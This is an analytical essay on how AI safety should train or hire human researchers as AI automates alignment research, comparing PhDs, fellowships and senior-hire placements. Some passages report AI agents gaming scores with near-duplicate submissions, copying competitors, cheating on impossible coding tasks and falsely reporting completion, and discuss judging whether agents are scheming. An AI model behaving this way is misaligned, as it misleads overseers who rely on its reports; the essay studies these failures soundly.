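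People had trouble telling which runs had gone well. In the third run, the researcher in charge thought every agent had stayed focused, but a closer look showed that one had copied a competitor and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the score. The researcher also dismissed a rerun of the blog-post task that contained some real work. Each run produces a couple of hundred submissions, which the agents describe in increasingly obscure language, so even a person who knows the problem well may struggle to keep up.

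## Will automated researchers need people with deep knowledge of the field?

AI agents already run experiments cheaply and well when a computer can score the result, so the case for training more people depends on work that no computer can score. The argument is that somebody has to judge that work, that judging it well takes deep context, and that people need time to acquire this context, so they have to start training before automated researchers take over. Each claim depends on the one before it, and some have much better evidence than others.

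### What a computer cannot score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality. In some research, the goal is to improve a number, such as the error of a model that predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes much alignment research, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was worth running and what the result means, but later experiments usually expose their mistakes. Conceptual research lacks this check. It includes describing dangers that no existing system poses, criticising methods that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

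Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical research, because people have a good record of judging normal science, and thinks this would then help with the conceptual work. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other methods for helping people judge difficult work. They could also examine models' internals and study how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. People might then reasonably trust an AI system's conceptual work without verifying every argument. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without any major conceptual advance that experiments cannot test. Somebody would still have to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk, which is partly conceptual work.

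If this is right, the field needs expert judges for fewer questions than the argument for training assumes, but it still needs some. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody split the task into small pieces and AI systems debated the important points. Such methods can add to a judge's knowledge but don't replace it. String theorists might also be unable to evaluate the research if it were superhuman, so experts may be most useful while AI research is roughly as good as that of the best human researchers.

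Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. This complicates training more people to judge research, because newcomers learn their mentor's judgement, which others in the field may think is wrong.

In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, automating experiments will not be enough to automate science. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, ran hundreds of experiments competently but made mistakes in deciding what to do next. But conceptual work may be easier to automate than it looks. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that frontier models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and purely conceptual work does not require waiting for experiments to finish.

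*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) ranked alignment tasks by how soon AI would do them. Writing in March, Africa expected near-complete automation of well-specified technical work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended work within one domain would take longer. The last tasks to be automated would be formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and strategic judgement about what the field should study. Africa did not expect substantial automation of either within 18 months (by about September 2027).

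To formalize the idea of a language model's persona, for example, researchers have to decide whether a persona is a state that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains many of its answers, or a cluster of similar internal activity. An AI system can propose many definitions, but somebody has to pick the one that captures the original worry, because later experiments will measure whatever that definition describes. Three of the five research agendas on Africa's team still lacked the right precise questions.

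The evidence for this ranking was thin. Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalization, and the main evidence on strategic judgement was that nobody had claimed to automate it. Africa also thought that a new way of checking claims about alignment could bring the date forward suddenly, and that research taste might turn out to be ordinary reasoning and search.

### Why human judges may miss the mistakes

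Judgement matters most when a company has to decide whether to release a more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

Deep knowledge of the field would help reviewers notice when separate pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose people start with even odds that the next system is scheming, and an agent then writes ten papers that each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all ten assume the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they may be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. A reviewer who read the papers one at a time might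 find nothing wrong with any of them. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to know the theory and the reasons to doubt it. Copies of one AI model also share their training and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so their papers are likely to have more weaknesses in common than papers by different people.

Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An agent might reveal an experiment's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of two models from the first half of 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Reviewers will also feel pressure to hurry because agents produce so much work.

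Most sciences correct their errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. There may not be 18 years to correct a mistaken safety assessment, because a company could rely on it to release a misaligned system.

This is a good argument that judgement matters, but a weaker one for training human judges. In the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents invent the metrics and increasingly write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reviews its grants. By then, some of the arguments may be too hard for any person to follow. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges carefully, and giving them better tools and procedures, will probably not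 be enough. They are more hopeful about finding ways to train agents that judge reliably.

Experts would still have a role in that project. To test whether a method helps judges, researchers need questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, then measuring how much the method improves the non-experts' verdicts. People with deep knowledge of the field could supply the correct answers, though this probably doesn't require thousands of people.

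### Do experienced people supervise AI better?

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when AI-written code is badly designed and explains how to fix it, while a junior often accepts the code and keeps building on it until somebody has to rewrite it.

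The interviewees expected this to change who they hire. At the time, technical organisations mostly wanted what MATS Research calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. A majority expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They reported a shortage of senior people who can mentor, so they preferred to hire researchers who need little supervision.

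MATS Research acknowledges that these are impressions from interviews, not measurements. The finding that judgement is scarce also suits the organisation, since its fellowship is partly meant to develop judgement. A reader who asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up was told that nobody had specifically checked, though the categories still seemed sound.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides measured evidence from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the person seemed at that particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, while an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert. A session was a "verified success" if the person achieved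 their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value and subject from the same month, and separated people who worked in software from everyone else.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
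| Gave up without writing any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experience helps, but most of the benefit comes early. In coding sessions, the verified success rate rises by at least 13 points between novice and intermediate users, and by no more than 5 points after that. For alignment, this suggests giving many people a working knowledge of the field before giving a few people a very deep one. An expert's success rate is at most 1.2 times an intermediate user's, far below the 2.8 times that a five-year training route needs to break even at a three-year median. However, success in a coding session is a poor measure of a researcher's value.

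The study may also understate the value of deep knowledge. A novice who accepts badly designed code can still have passing tests and tell Claude that the job is done, and both count as evidence of success. Claude also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, which biases the results in the other direction. One sign of expertise was a tendency to correct Claude, which might happen more often in sessions that go well.

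Earlier tools seem to have helped beginners more. MIT Sloan describes a study of an AI coding assistant at three technology companies, where less experienced developers' productivity rose more. Perhaps an assistant that suggests the next few lines supplies knowledge beginners lack, while an agent that does the whole job leaves the user to specify the task and check the result, which beginners do badly. If so, the value of experience could change again with the next tools.

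Other studies describe supervision without measuring how much experience improves it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' experience. It reports that developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept the complex parts for themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers also have to keep up their understanding of code they didn't write. In research more broadly, *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) identified eight skills in published studies and found that domain expertise, combined with oversight of AI output, came up most often. How often studies mention a skill is weak evidence of how much of it a person needs.

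In the closest thing to a direct test in alignment, Chen and colleagues found that agents did as well without experienced researchers' ideas as with them. But those agents received a score after every attempt, so they had less need of anyone's judgement.

### Could AI learn to judge?

AI may acquire research taste faster than people do. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers to predict which idea in a pair would perform better, and gave it a tool for finding related work. On 45 new pairs from language research, some of them about alignment, the model picked the winner 64.4% of the time. Five experts also judged each pair, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance.

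The sample was small, and the system got 29 answers right to the experts' 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 27, but this overstates their performance because the researchers chose the best ones after seeing their answers. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, the system was right 77% of the time.

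The experts' score is the more troubling result for people who favour training. About two-thirds of the experts had published on the topic they were judging, yet as a group they did not do visibly better than guessing. If research taste means the ability to predict which method will win on a benchmark, experienced researchers may not have much of it.

But the system had learned from thousands of pairs with known winners, and leading models without that training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to smaller models, using 11,488 pairs that were also labelled from benchmark results. Nobody has a similar collection of conceptual alignment arguments labelled with the correct verdicts, and it is hard to see how to make one without asking the experts whose judgement is in question.

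More recently, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents choose to study when nobody has trained them to choose well. The researchers gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The proposals had only 18% as much in common with papers that people published in those areas in 2026 as those papers had with one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. Giving them more information about the field, or having them write up to 17 times as many proposals, did little to close the gap.

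Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the agents' ideas were better than people's, in which case failing to match them would not matter. Experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals scored below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. However, experts in the experiment by Wen, Si and colleagues were very bad at predicting success. Some of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

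### Newcomers who never catch up

A commenter on Bergal's March 2026 post about field-building guessed that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind frontier AI in research ability. The commenter, who called the threshold for keeping up "intelligence escape velocity," expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028. On this view, field-builders should already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

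Someone replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and most of it by helping others understand what is happening and what they could do about it. The commenter accepted that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but thought that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators. This reply may be a good reason to recruit people into AI safety, but it does not support training them as alignment researchers.

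Another reply was that these programmes attract very able people, who will use AI to improve their own skills, and that nobody needs five years of research to be useful. The commenter agreed about the five years but argued that soon anyone without a minimum of context will manage AI agents no better than another agent could. This is close to the argument for deep context, and it would be a reason to train fewer people for longer.

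A person can also be less capable than AI and still be useful. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of flawed safety arguments and a human reviewer misses half. If their mistakes are independent, only 5% of the flawed arguments get past both, so adding the weaker reviewer halves the number missed. A second copy of the same AI might catch almost nothing extra, because it would tend to miss the same ones. The person adds nothing, though, if the AI already catches everything they would. Newcomers may therefore do more good by studying what AI reviewers tend to miss than by learning to do research that AI does slightly better.

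There may be few such jobs, as Bradt warned. Bowkis and colleagues picture the human role in later stages as that of a funding body, which employs far fewer people than it funds. They also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new papers for people to check, which would further reduce the reading. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) raises the possibility that experienced staff in the wider labor market will give AI the work they used to give juniors.

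The number of jobs will depend partly on how many organisations want to reach their own verdict. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing the pace of research at Anthropic alone, and a government can't get an independent opinion from a company's own experts. A few hundred new judges would be a large increase for such a small field, but far more people than that are already training as fellows, and employers would probably fill many of the jobs with experienced people.

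AI might also shorten the training. If a newcomer could learn in six months what now takes two years, they would have more time to do useful work before research is automated, under any forecast of when that happens. But this weakens the case for starting now, because someone who waited for a better AI tutor could partly catch up. A tutor would help most with what researchers have written down, such as papers and accounts of failed projects. Learning which of ten plausible experiments to run may still require doing research with somebody who chooses well.

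### How would anyone become senior?

Some of what a senior researcher knows is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses an economic model to describe how such knowledge passes from one generation to the next. A novice learns by working beside an expert. The expert can't simply sell the knowledge, because nobody could verify what the novice had received, so the novice does routine work in exchange. If machines can do that work more cheaply, the novice has less to offer and the expert has less reason to take them on.

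Alignment fellowships resemble this arrangement, because fellows run experiments for mentors who teach them, and agents can now run many of the same experiments at a lower hourly cost. Unlike a firm, a fellowship can rely on donors to pay stipends and on mentors who want the field to grow, so fellows' work doesn't have to cover the whole cost of training them. But stipends don't give mentors more time. The more research a mentor can produce in an afternoon of directing agents, the more they give up by spending that afternoon with a fellow.

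*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models how far this could go in firms generally. In the model, juniors in 2022 could do half of the work, the part that followed known procedures, and by 2035 AI lets them do 57% of the work. If people become senior only by practising on work that AI does not cover, firms produce new seniors at 36% of the earlier rate. That figure is modelled, not observed, and depends heavily on the assumption about practice. The paper also suggests that firms could be slow to notice the problem, because juniors with AI would handle a wider range of tasks than their predecessors while understanding each one less deeply.

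Employers could instead give juniors different work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* suggests that entry-level jobs may shift towards independent problem-solving, critical judgement and evaluation, which employers used to expect from more experienced staff. Juniors would then practise the skills that matter most, but employers would favour applicants who already had them. The AI safety organisations that MATS Research interviewed were already hiring this way because they had too few people to supervise beginners.

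Trainees could also practise judgement directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose a research project in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The same exercise could train newcomers, who would find out within days which flaws they had missed. Trainees could also read the early notes from a finished project, choose the next experiment, and then compare their choice with what happened. But both exercises need questions with known answers, so trainees would still depend on senior researchers to learn to judge conceptual work. Senior researchers already have too little time for them.

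## Which still pays: a fellowship, a PhD or hiring experienced people?

A fellowship mainly teaches people to carry out a research project, while a PhD also gives them years to choose their own projects. An employer can skip both by hiring someone who learned to choose problems in another field. AI agents are already much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running, so the PhD probably teaches the more lasting skill. However, the student may finish too late to use it.

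### The PhD

Most advice about alignment PhDs is older than the agents that now run alignment experiments. Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* dates from November 2024 and Lawsen's post from 2023. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* is still online, but its text dates back to at least December 2023, when Benjamin Hilton recorded an audio version. Chughtai recommends Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, so that also predates 2025. These guides are probably still right about what a PhD teaches, but a student can't learn from them how long those skills will stay useful.

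Their case for the PhD is mostly about research taste. Students try their own ideas, find out which ones fail, and slowly get better at telling good ideas from bad ones. Chughtai thinks AI safety lacks people who can come up with a new research agenda and lead it, and notes that such people often have PhDs. Gleave argues that the usual alternatives are much worse at producing research leads, but accepts that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles.

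80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. This is weaker evidence for doing a PhD than it looks, because many of them trained when there were few fellowships, and universities pick students who already show promise. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an undated essay by someone who quit an AI safety PhD in Germany, points out that the people leading interpretability (the study of how models work internally) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

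A PhD also provides several years of funding, which is hard to get for independent research. Students usually have more say over their topic than employees do, but some professors hire a student for a specific project, and a supervisor who dislikes an idea can usually stop it. One commenter on Chughtai's post adds that studying in the United States is among the easiest ways for foreigners to get long-term permission to work there.

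The essay against PhDs also includes a less obvious argument for them. Someone who takes a job at a safety organisation usually displaces another candidate who cares about safety. A PhD student may instead take a place that would have gone to someone with no interest in safety, so the field gains a researcher. This depends on the student working on safety, which not every supervisor will allow.

The essay's main objection is that academics are too far from the companies building the most advanced models. They don't hear which safety problems are urgent, so they may spend years on a problem that nobody has. They also can't examine the internals of unreleased models, and they have little computing power. In the comments, the author called the lack of computing power a medium-sized problem. A student can often show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, but someone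 with a bigger budget then has to find the result promising enough to try at full scale. Work on interpretability and benchmarks is less affected.

Another complaint about PhDs is slow feedback. A project can last months or years, and a student may see the supervisor once a week. But MATS fellows can also expect only about an hour a week with their mentor, so the difference in supervision may be smaller than the essay suggests. And if agents can run an experiment in two days that used to take a student two months, the student finds out much sooner that an idea was bad and can see many more ideas fail before graduating.

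Students would then have to choose more ambitious thesis projects. *PhD Resources*, a 2026 guide to doctoral study, advises them to use AI aggressively for coding and implementation, and warns that small model changes and benchmark gains no longer make a good thesis. A student who follows this advice spends more of the degree on work AI agents still do badly.

Like Lawsen, 80,000 Hours says the choice "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It gave this advice when it thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s, so the advice fits a median timeline of ten years better than one of three. Lawsen also argues that short timelines are especially bad for academics, because if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up today's leading models, which are hard to study at a university.

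PhD students can limit the damage by leaving if AI arrives early. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists the three to seven years a PhD takes among its objections, but its author had decided before starting to review the choice later and leave if it no longer made sense. At that review, the author was unhappy and unproductive, and left. The author thinks many students stay too long because quitting feels like failure. Setting a review date in advance seems wise for anyone who expects AI soon. If AI arrives late, the graduate can become a professor and train others, or work for a government agency, where the degree counts for more than at a start-up.

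Applying to a PhD takes little time and money compared with doing one. Chughtai guesses that it takes a few days to a few weeks of full-time work and costs around $80 per application. Many American deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following autumn, so applicants have nine months to reconsider. Reference letters are the hard part because they have to come from established researchers who have supervised the applicant.

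The "Anchor" track of the MATS Residency now employs capable researchers for two years to develop their own agenda, as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. A five-year degree would have to make someone twice as valuable per year as the two-year track to justify the extra time at a three-year median, but only 23% more valuable at a ten-year median. However, the Residency takes few people and expects a substantial body of work, so it can't replace the PhD for beginners.

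### The fellowship

A fellowship is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how soon AI will automate research. If automation comes early, a fellow has at least had some time to contribute. If it comes late, the fellowship helps with a PhD application. According to 80,000 Hours, getting into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Fellows can write such papers, and their mentors can write reference letters. A fellowship is also a good way to check whether one can go straight into the field without a PhD. Lawsen thinks that starting a PhD before checking this looks like a mistake, especially when timelines are short.

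A fellowship also works as a job trial. An employer learns far more from four months of someone's work than from an interview, and the fellow finds out whether they like the job. Anthropic hired over 40% of its first cohort of fellows.

However, mentors usually propose the projects, so the employer mainly learns how well the fellow carries out somebody else's idea. Three or four months may be too short to show whether a fellow can find a good problem alone, or notice that a project has failed and choose a better one. MATS seems to agree, since it says the problems its Residency is meant for often require years of concentrated effort.

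Fellowships could test independence better by giving fellows AI agents to direct. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its cofounder Benjamin Todd said he expects many organisations to have fewer junior staff and more managers who each oversee many agents. Qureshi, the interviewer, summarises Todd's advice as learning skills that make AI systems more useful, and gives the example of engineers who review AI-written code and are now busier and more valuable than ever.

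Five agents working for 48 hours, as in the August study by Chen and colleagues, would cost $5,280 at April's rate of $22 per agent-hour. MATS gives a fellow $24,000 for computing, which is enough for four such runs. The fellow could choose the question for each run, decide which results to believe and defend that decision to a mentor, who would see four examples of the fellow's judgement instead of one. The fellow should probably do at least one experiment by hand first, because someone who has never designed an experiment will find it hard to spot a badly designed one.

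Some employers already expect newcomers to know how to use agents. Anthropic's four-month Conceptual Reasoning Fellow programme is for people with a PhD or equivalent experience in fields such as philosophy, economics and law, yet it requires applicants to use Claude and Claude Code in their daily work. A fellowship that teaches only how to train and test a model may not prepare people for what employers expect on their first day.

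Fellowships are also hard to get into, and so are the jobs that follow. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a first-person account of a full-time move into AI safety that began in March 2025 and included about seven months spent mainly on applications. It concludes that beginners have almost no chance of getting "entry-level" positions. It advises people with savings and short timelines to stop applying, find a project that needs help and offer to do something specific for it.

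This can show independence in a way that a fellowship may not. A contributor to the post describes handing over Alignment Ecosystem Development, an organisation that runs online resources for the field, to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while without direction. But few people can afford to work unpaid. One commenter recommends having at least six months' more savings than the plan requires, and others warn people with dependents or student debt not to try it. The approach also suits small projects better than alignment experiments that need expensive computing.

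### Hiring experienced people

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened applications for the Anthropic Residency, a research placement for people who have already led ambitious technical work elsewhere. It lasts six weeks, three months or six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It is open to professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, and it doesn't require a background in machine learning. Each resident gets a mentor, a computing budget and time to study. The aim is for every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

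Anthropic's stated reason is that, as models improve, AI research depends more and more on people who can set an agenda and tell which work is worth doing. It thinks senior people in quantitative fields often have these skills already and only need to learn about frontier AI. It adds that many of today's senior AI researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

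The Residency is good evidence of what one leading company believes it lacks, since the company is willing to pay a lot for it. It is less clear whether that belief is right, and there are no results yet because applications closed on 22 November 2026. The physicists who became senior AI researchers are those whose move succeeded, and many had years to learn the field. A physicist's taste also comes partly from knowing which ideas in physics have failed, and a newcomer to alignment lacks the equivalent knowledge of that field. In Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, a senior engineer new to a programming language counted as a beginner, and beginners did much worse.

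Residents will also start on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. This is a sensible way to learn, but it means a six-week placement, like a fellowship, may not show whether someone can frame an alignment agenda, though a six-month placement might.

A resident's pay works out at $6,700 to $9,600 a week, 1.7 to 2.5 times the $3,850 that Anthropic pays its fellows. Both also need computing power, and if residents used as much as the fellows' $15,000 a month, their total weekly cost would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times a fellow's. Each also takes up a mentor's time, which may be scarcer than money. If a resident can supervise others after six months and a fellow needs two years, the mentor's time is probably better spent on the resident.

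MATS is recruiting from the same group. The "Bridge" track of its Residency is for experienced researchers from neighbouring fields, including professors on sabbatical, and explicitly excludes people who are new to research. Two programmes of this kind appeared within months of each other, which suggests that demand is moving towards experienced people, as the hiring managers MATS Research interviewed had expected.

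Experienced people can expect more useful years than new graduates when AI is close. Under the model used earlier, with a three-year median, a 50-year-old professor who needs half a year to retrain and retires at 65 can expect 3.7 useful years, and a 22-year-old who needs a year and a half can expect 3.1. At a ten-year median, the professor can expect 8.8 and the graduate about 12, assuming the graduate also works until 65. So if the two were equally good, the professor would be the better recruit under short timelines and the graduate under long ones. In practice, the professor probably contributes more per year at first, and the graduate may catch up if there is time.

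### Are safety organisations still hiring beginners?

Safety organisations rarely publish how many beginners they hire, so the evidence is mostly interviews and personal accounts. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* reports that the number of applicants has been growing very fast, but gives no figures. Rejections could therefore be rising even if organisations hire as many juniors as before. One commenter on the post thought the field lacks the money for more jobs, while others thought it has the money but too few people to mentor beginners and assess applicants.

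The history of bank tellers gives some reason to doubt that junior jobs will disappear soon. According to Todd, cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only when people started banking on their phones. Similarly, if agents make alignment projects cheaper, organisations might run more of them and need somebody to look after each one.

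But banks could open a branch wherever there were enough customers, while a new research project needs someone who can choose a good question and lead the work. If such people are scarce, cheaper experiments won't create many junior jobs. Hiring experienced people might then help beginners in the long run, since each new research lead can take on a few of them. The phase of rising employment could also be much shorter than 20 years, because AI is improving far faster than cash machines did.

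### A graduate, a PhD student and a professor

The table compares a slower and a quicker choice for three people in December 2026. It shows how many times more valuable per year the slower choice has to make a person to make up for the lost time. The medians are for the date when AI replaces that person's work.

| Person | Slower choice | Quicker choice | Factor at a 3-year median | Factor at a 10-year median |
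|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-year-old graduate | PhD from September 2027 | Courses and fellowships until mid-2028 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Fourth-year PhD student | Finish in 18 months | Take a safety job now | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Physics professor | Six-month placement | Six-week placement | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Suppose the graduate has a computer science degree and a workshop paper, and could get into a decent PhD programme. The calculation assumes they spend the first nine months on courses either way, then work at half productivity until they finish training. At a three-year median, the PhD has to make them 1.8 times as valuable as the quicker route would. That is possible for someone with an excellent supervisor and an alignment project, but a fellowship is the better choice for most. At a ten-year median, the factor is only 1.2, and a graduate who wants to lead research should probably take the PhD.

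The graduate doesn't have to choose yet. They can apply for a PhD this month, start an introductory course in January and decide in September, when they will know more about AI progress and how much they like research. Without publications, they would probably need a fellowship or a research assistant job before a good PhD programme would take them.

Todd advises young people to plan for somewhat longer timelines than established people do, because they can still greatly increase their ability to help. He guesses that someone with ten years' experience in government might do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the median timeline is three years, ten years of preparation must make someone ten times as effective to break even, which is the bottom of Todd's range. If the median is ten years, twice as effective is enough. Experience is unlikely to increase a researcher's output as much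 as an official's influence, and AI may replace the researcher sooner. Todd's advice is therefore a better argument for a career in policy than for a PhD.

The PhD student has already had most of the practice in choosing problems that a degree provides. If their thesis has nothing to do with alignment and a safety team offers them a job, they should take it. At a three-year median, finishing the degree would have to make them 41% more valuable to be worth it, and a certificate and one more thesis chapter probably wouldn't add that much. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also advises PhD students to take the chance to do research at a lab if they get it, and says that a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing.

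At a ten-year median, finishing has to add only 11%, so it is worthwhile if the student wants to become a professor or work in government. The required gain is also smaller if the thesis is useful for alignment or the student is nearly done. With six months left, it is about 12% at a three-year median and 4% at a ten-year median, so most students in that position should probably finish.

A student without a job offer should be more careful. Leaving for a fellowship means giving up a stable income for a few months of funding and another round of applications. Pausing the PhD is safer where the university allows it, and Hobbhahn did this before joining MATS. Chughtai also warns that leaving may upset the student's supervisor and make academics think less of people who work on AI safety.

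The length of the placement matters little for the professor. At a three-year median, twenty extra weeks with a mentor are worthwhile if they make the professor at least 9% more effective. That seems likely for someone entering a new field, so the longer placement is better even if AI is close. Delaying the move matters more. A professor who waits a year for their next sabbatical loses 21% of their expected useful years at a three-year median and 7% at a ten-year median. A professor who missed this autumn's deadlines can apply to MATS when applications reopen in March 2027.

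If the median is three years away, the professor should take leave as soon as possible and work on alignment full-time, because PhD students they recruited next year would probably graduate too late. If the median is ten years away, they might do more good by returning to the university after the placement and moving their research group into alignment. The field would then gain a supervisor as well as a researcher, and students who started in 2028 would finish around 2033, three years before the median.

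If the professor's judgement in physics doesn't carry over to alignment research, Anthropic will have spent about $40,000 to $58,000 on pay for a six-week trial, and the professor will have spent a summer on it.

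## Should funders pay for training now or save for AI labor?

A MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget come to $43,200. Agents cost $22 an hour in the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, so the same money would buy nearly 2,000 hours of automated research. A funder who waited would probably get more and better research for it. But each hour of an agent's work can be used only once, while a fellow may do useful work for years and train others.

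### The case for spending now

Bergal's March 2026 post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues for spending now. Capacity-building is Coefficient Giving's name for field-building, and Bergal's team there gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The argument starts from the multiplier effect of recruitment. Someone in AI safety could spend a few weeks on research or on persuading an equally talented friend to join the field. If the friend stays for a whole career, recruiting them nearly doubles what the person achieves in a lifetime.

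This works only if a few weeks of the person's own research are worth less than the friend's career, and if people that talented can be persuaded to change their plans. It also assumes that the friend's work will have some value. The commenter who expects half of all newcomers to lag behind AI forever would dispute that.

Short timelines weaken the argument less than one might expect. If it takes three months to recruit someone who then does three years of useful work, each month of recruiting produces 12 months of work. If AI replaces the recruit after one year, each month still produces four. Bergal said short timelines count mainly against work with much younger people, such as high school students, because many others do something useful within a year. The model of useful years gives a similar result. If the median time until AI replaces researchers is three years, a 16-year-old who would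 start research at 22 has a 25% chance of starting before that happens, compared with 79% for a newcomer who needs one year to start.

Bergal's evidence that programmes can change careers comes partly from the funder's 2023 survey. Unprompted, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. Some may have thought of the funder's grantees first because the funder was asking.

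Even an accurate answer would not show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important but had mostly sped up the move into AI governance. The survey also missed people who went through the same programmes and then left for other work, and it did not compare the programmes' costs.

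Effective altruism conferences were the most common answer after university groups and 80,000 Hours. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, seven named Redwood's bootcamps and five named an online safety course. These results support introducing people to the field more than teaching them research, though more respondents would probably name MATS in a new survey. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive on how small MATS was at first. The funder made its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, when the future MATS was a student side project, and the first round had five fellows.

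Bergal once split time between capacity-building grants and technical research grants, but dropped the research grants because capacity-building seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Bergal now thinks technical research opportunities are much better than they were in 2021, so the advantage of capacity-building has probably shrunk.

### The case for saving

The price of AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

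The rate at which costs fall varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when the score is first reached, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 a year on another.

Even the slowest of these rates seems to favour waiting. Money saved for alignment research is worthless after the deadline, so a funder who waits needs enough extra research to offset the chance that the deadline comes first. If the median deadline is three years away, that chance is 21% over the next year, and a dollar saved for a year has to buy 1.26 times as much research as a dollar spent now. If the median is one year away, it has to buy twice as much. A 13-fold fall in price would be more than enough in either case.

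However, the same calculation would favour waiting again next year and the year after, so a funder who saves needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, the funder could still be holding the money when the deadline came. Some research also has to happen in order, as Ord's point about serial depth implies, so even a very large sum spent in the last month could not make up for starting late.

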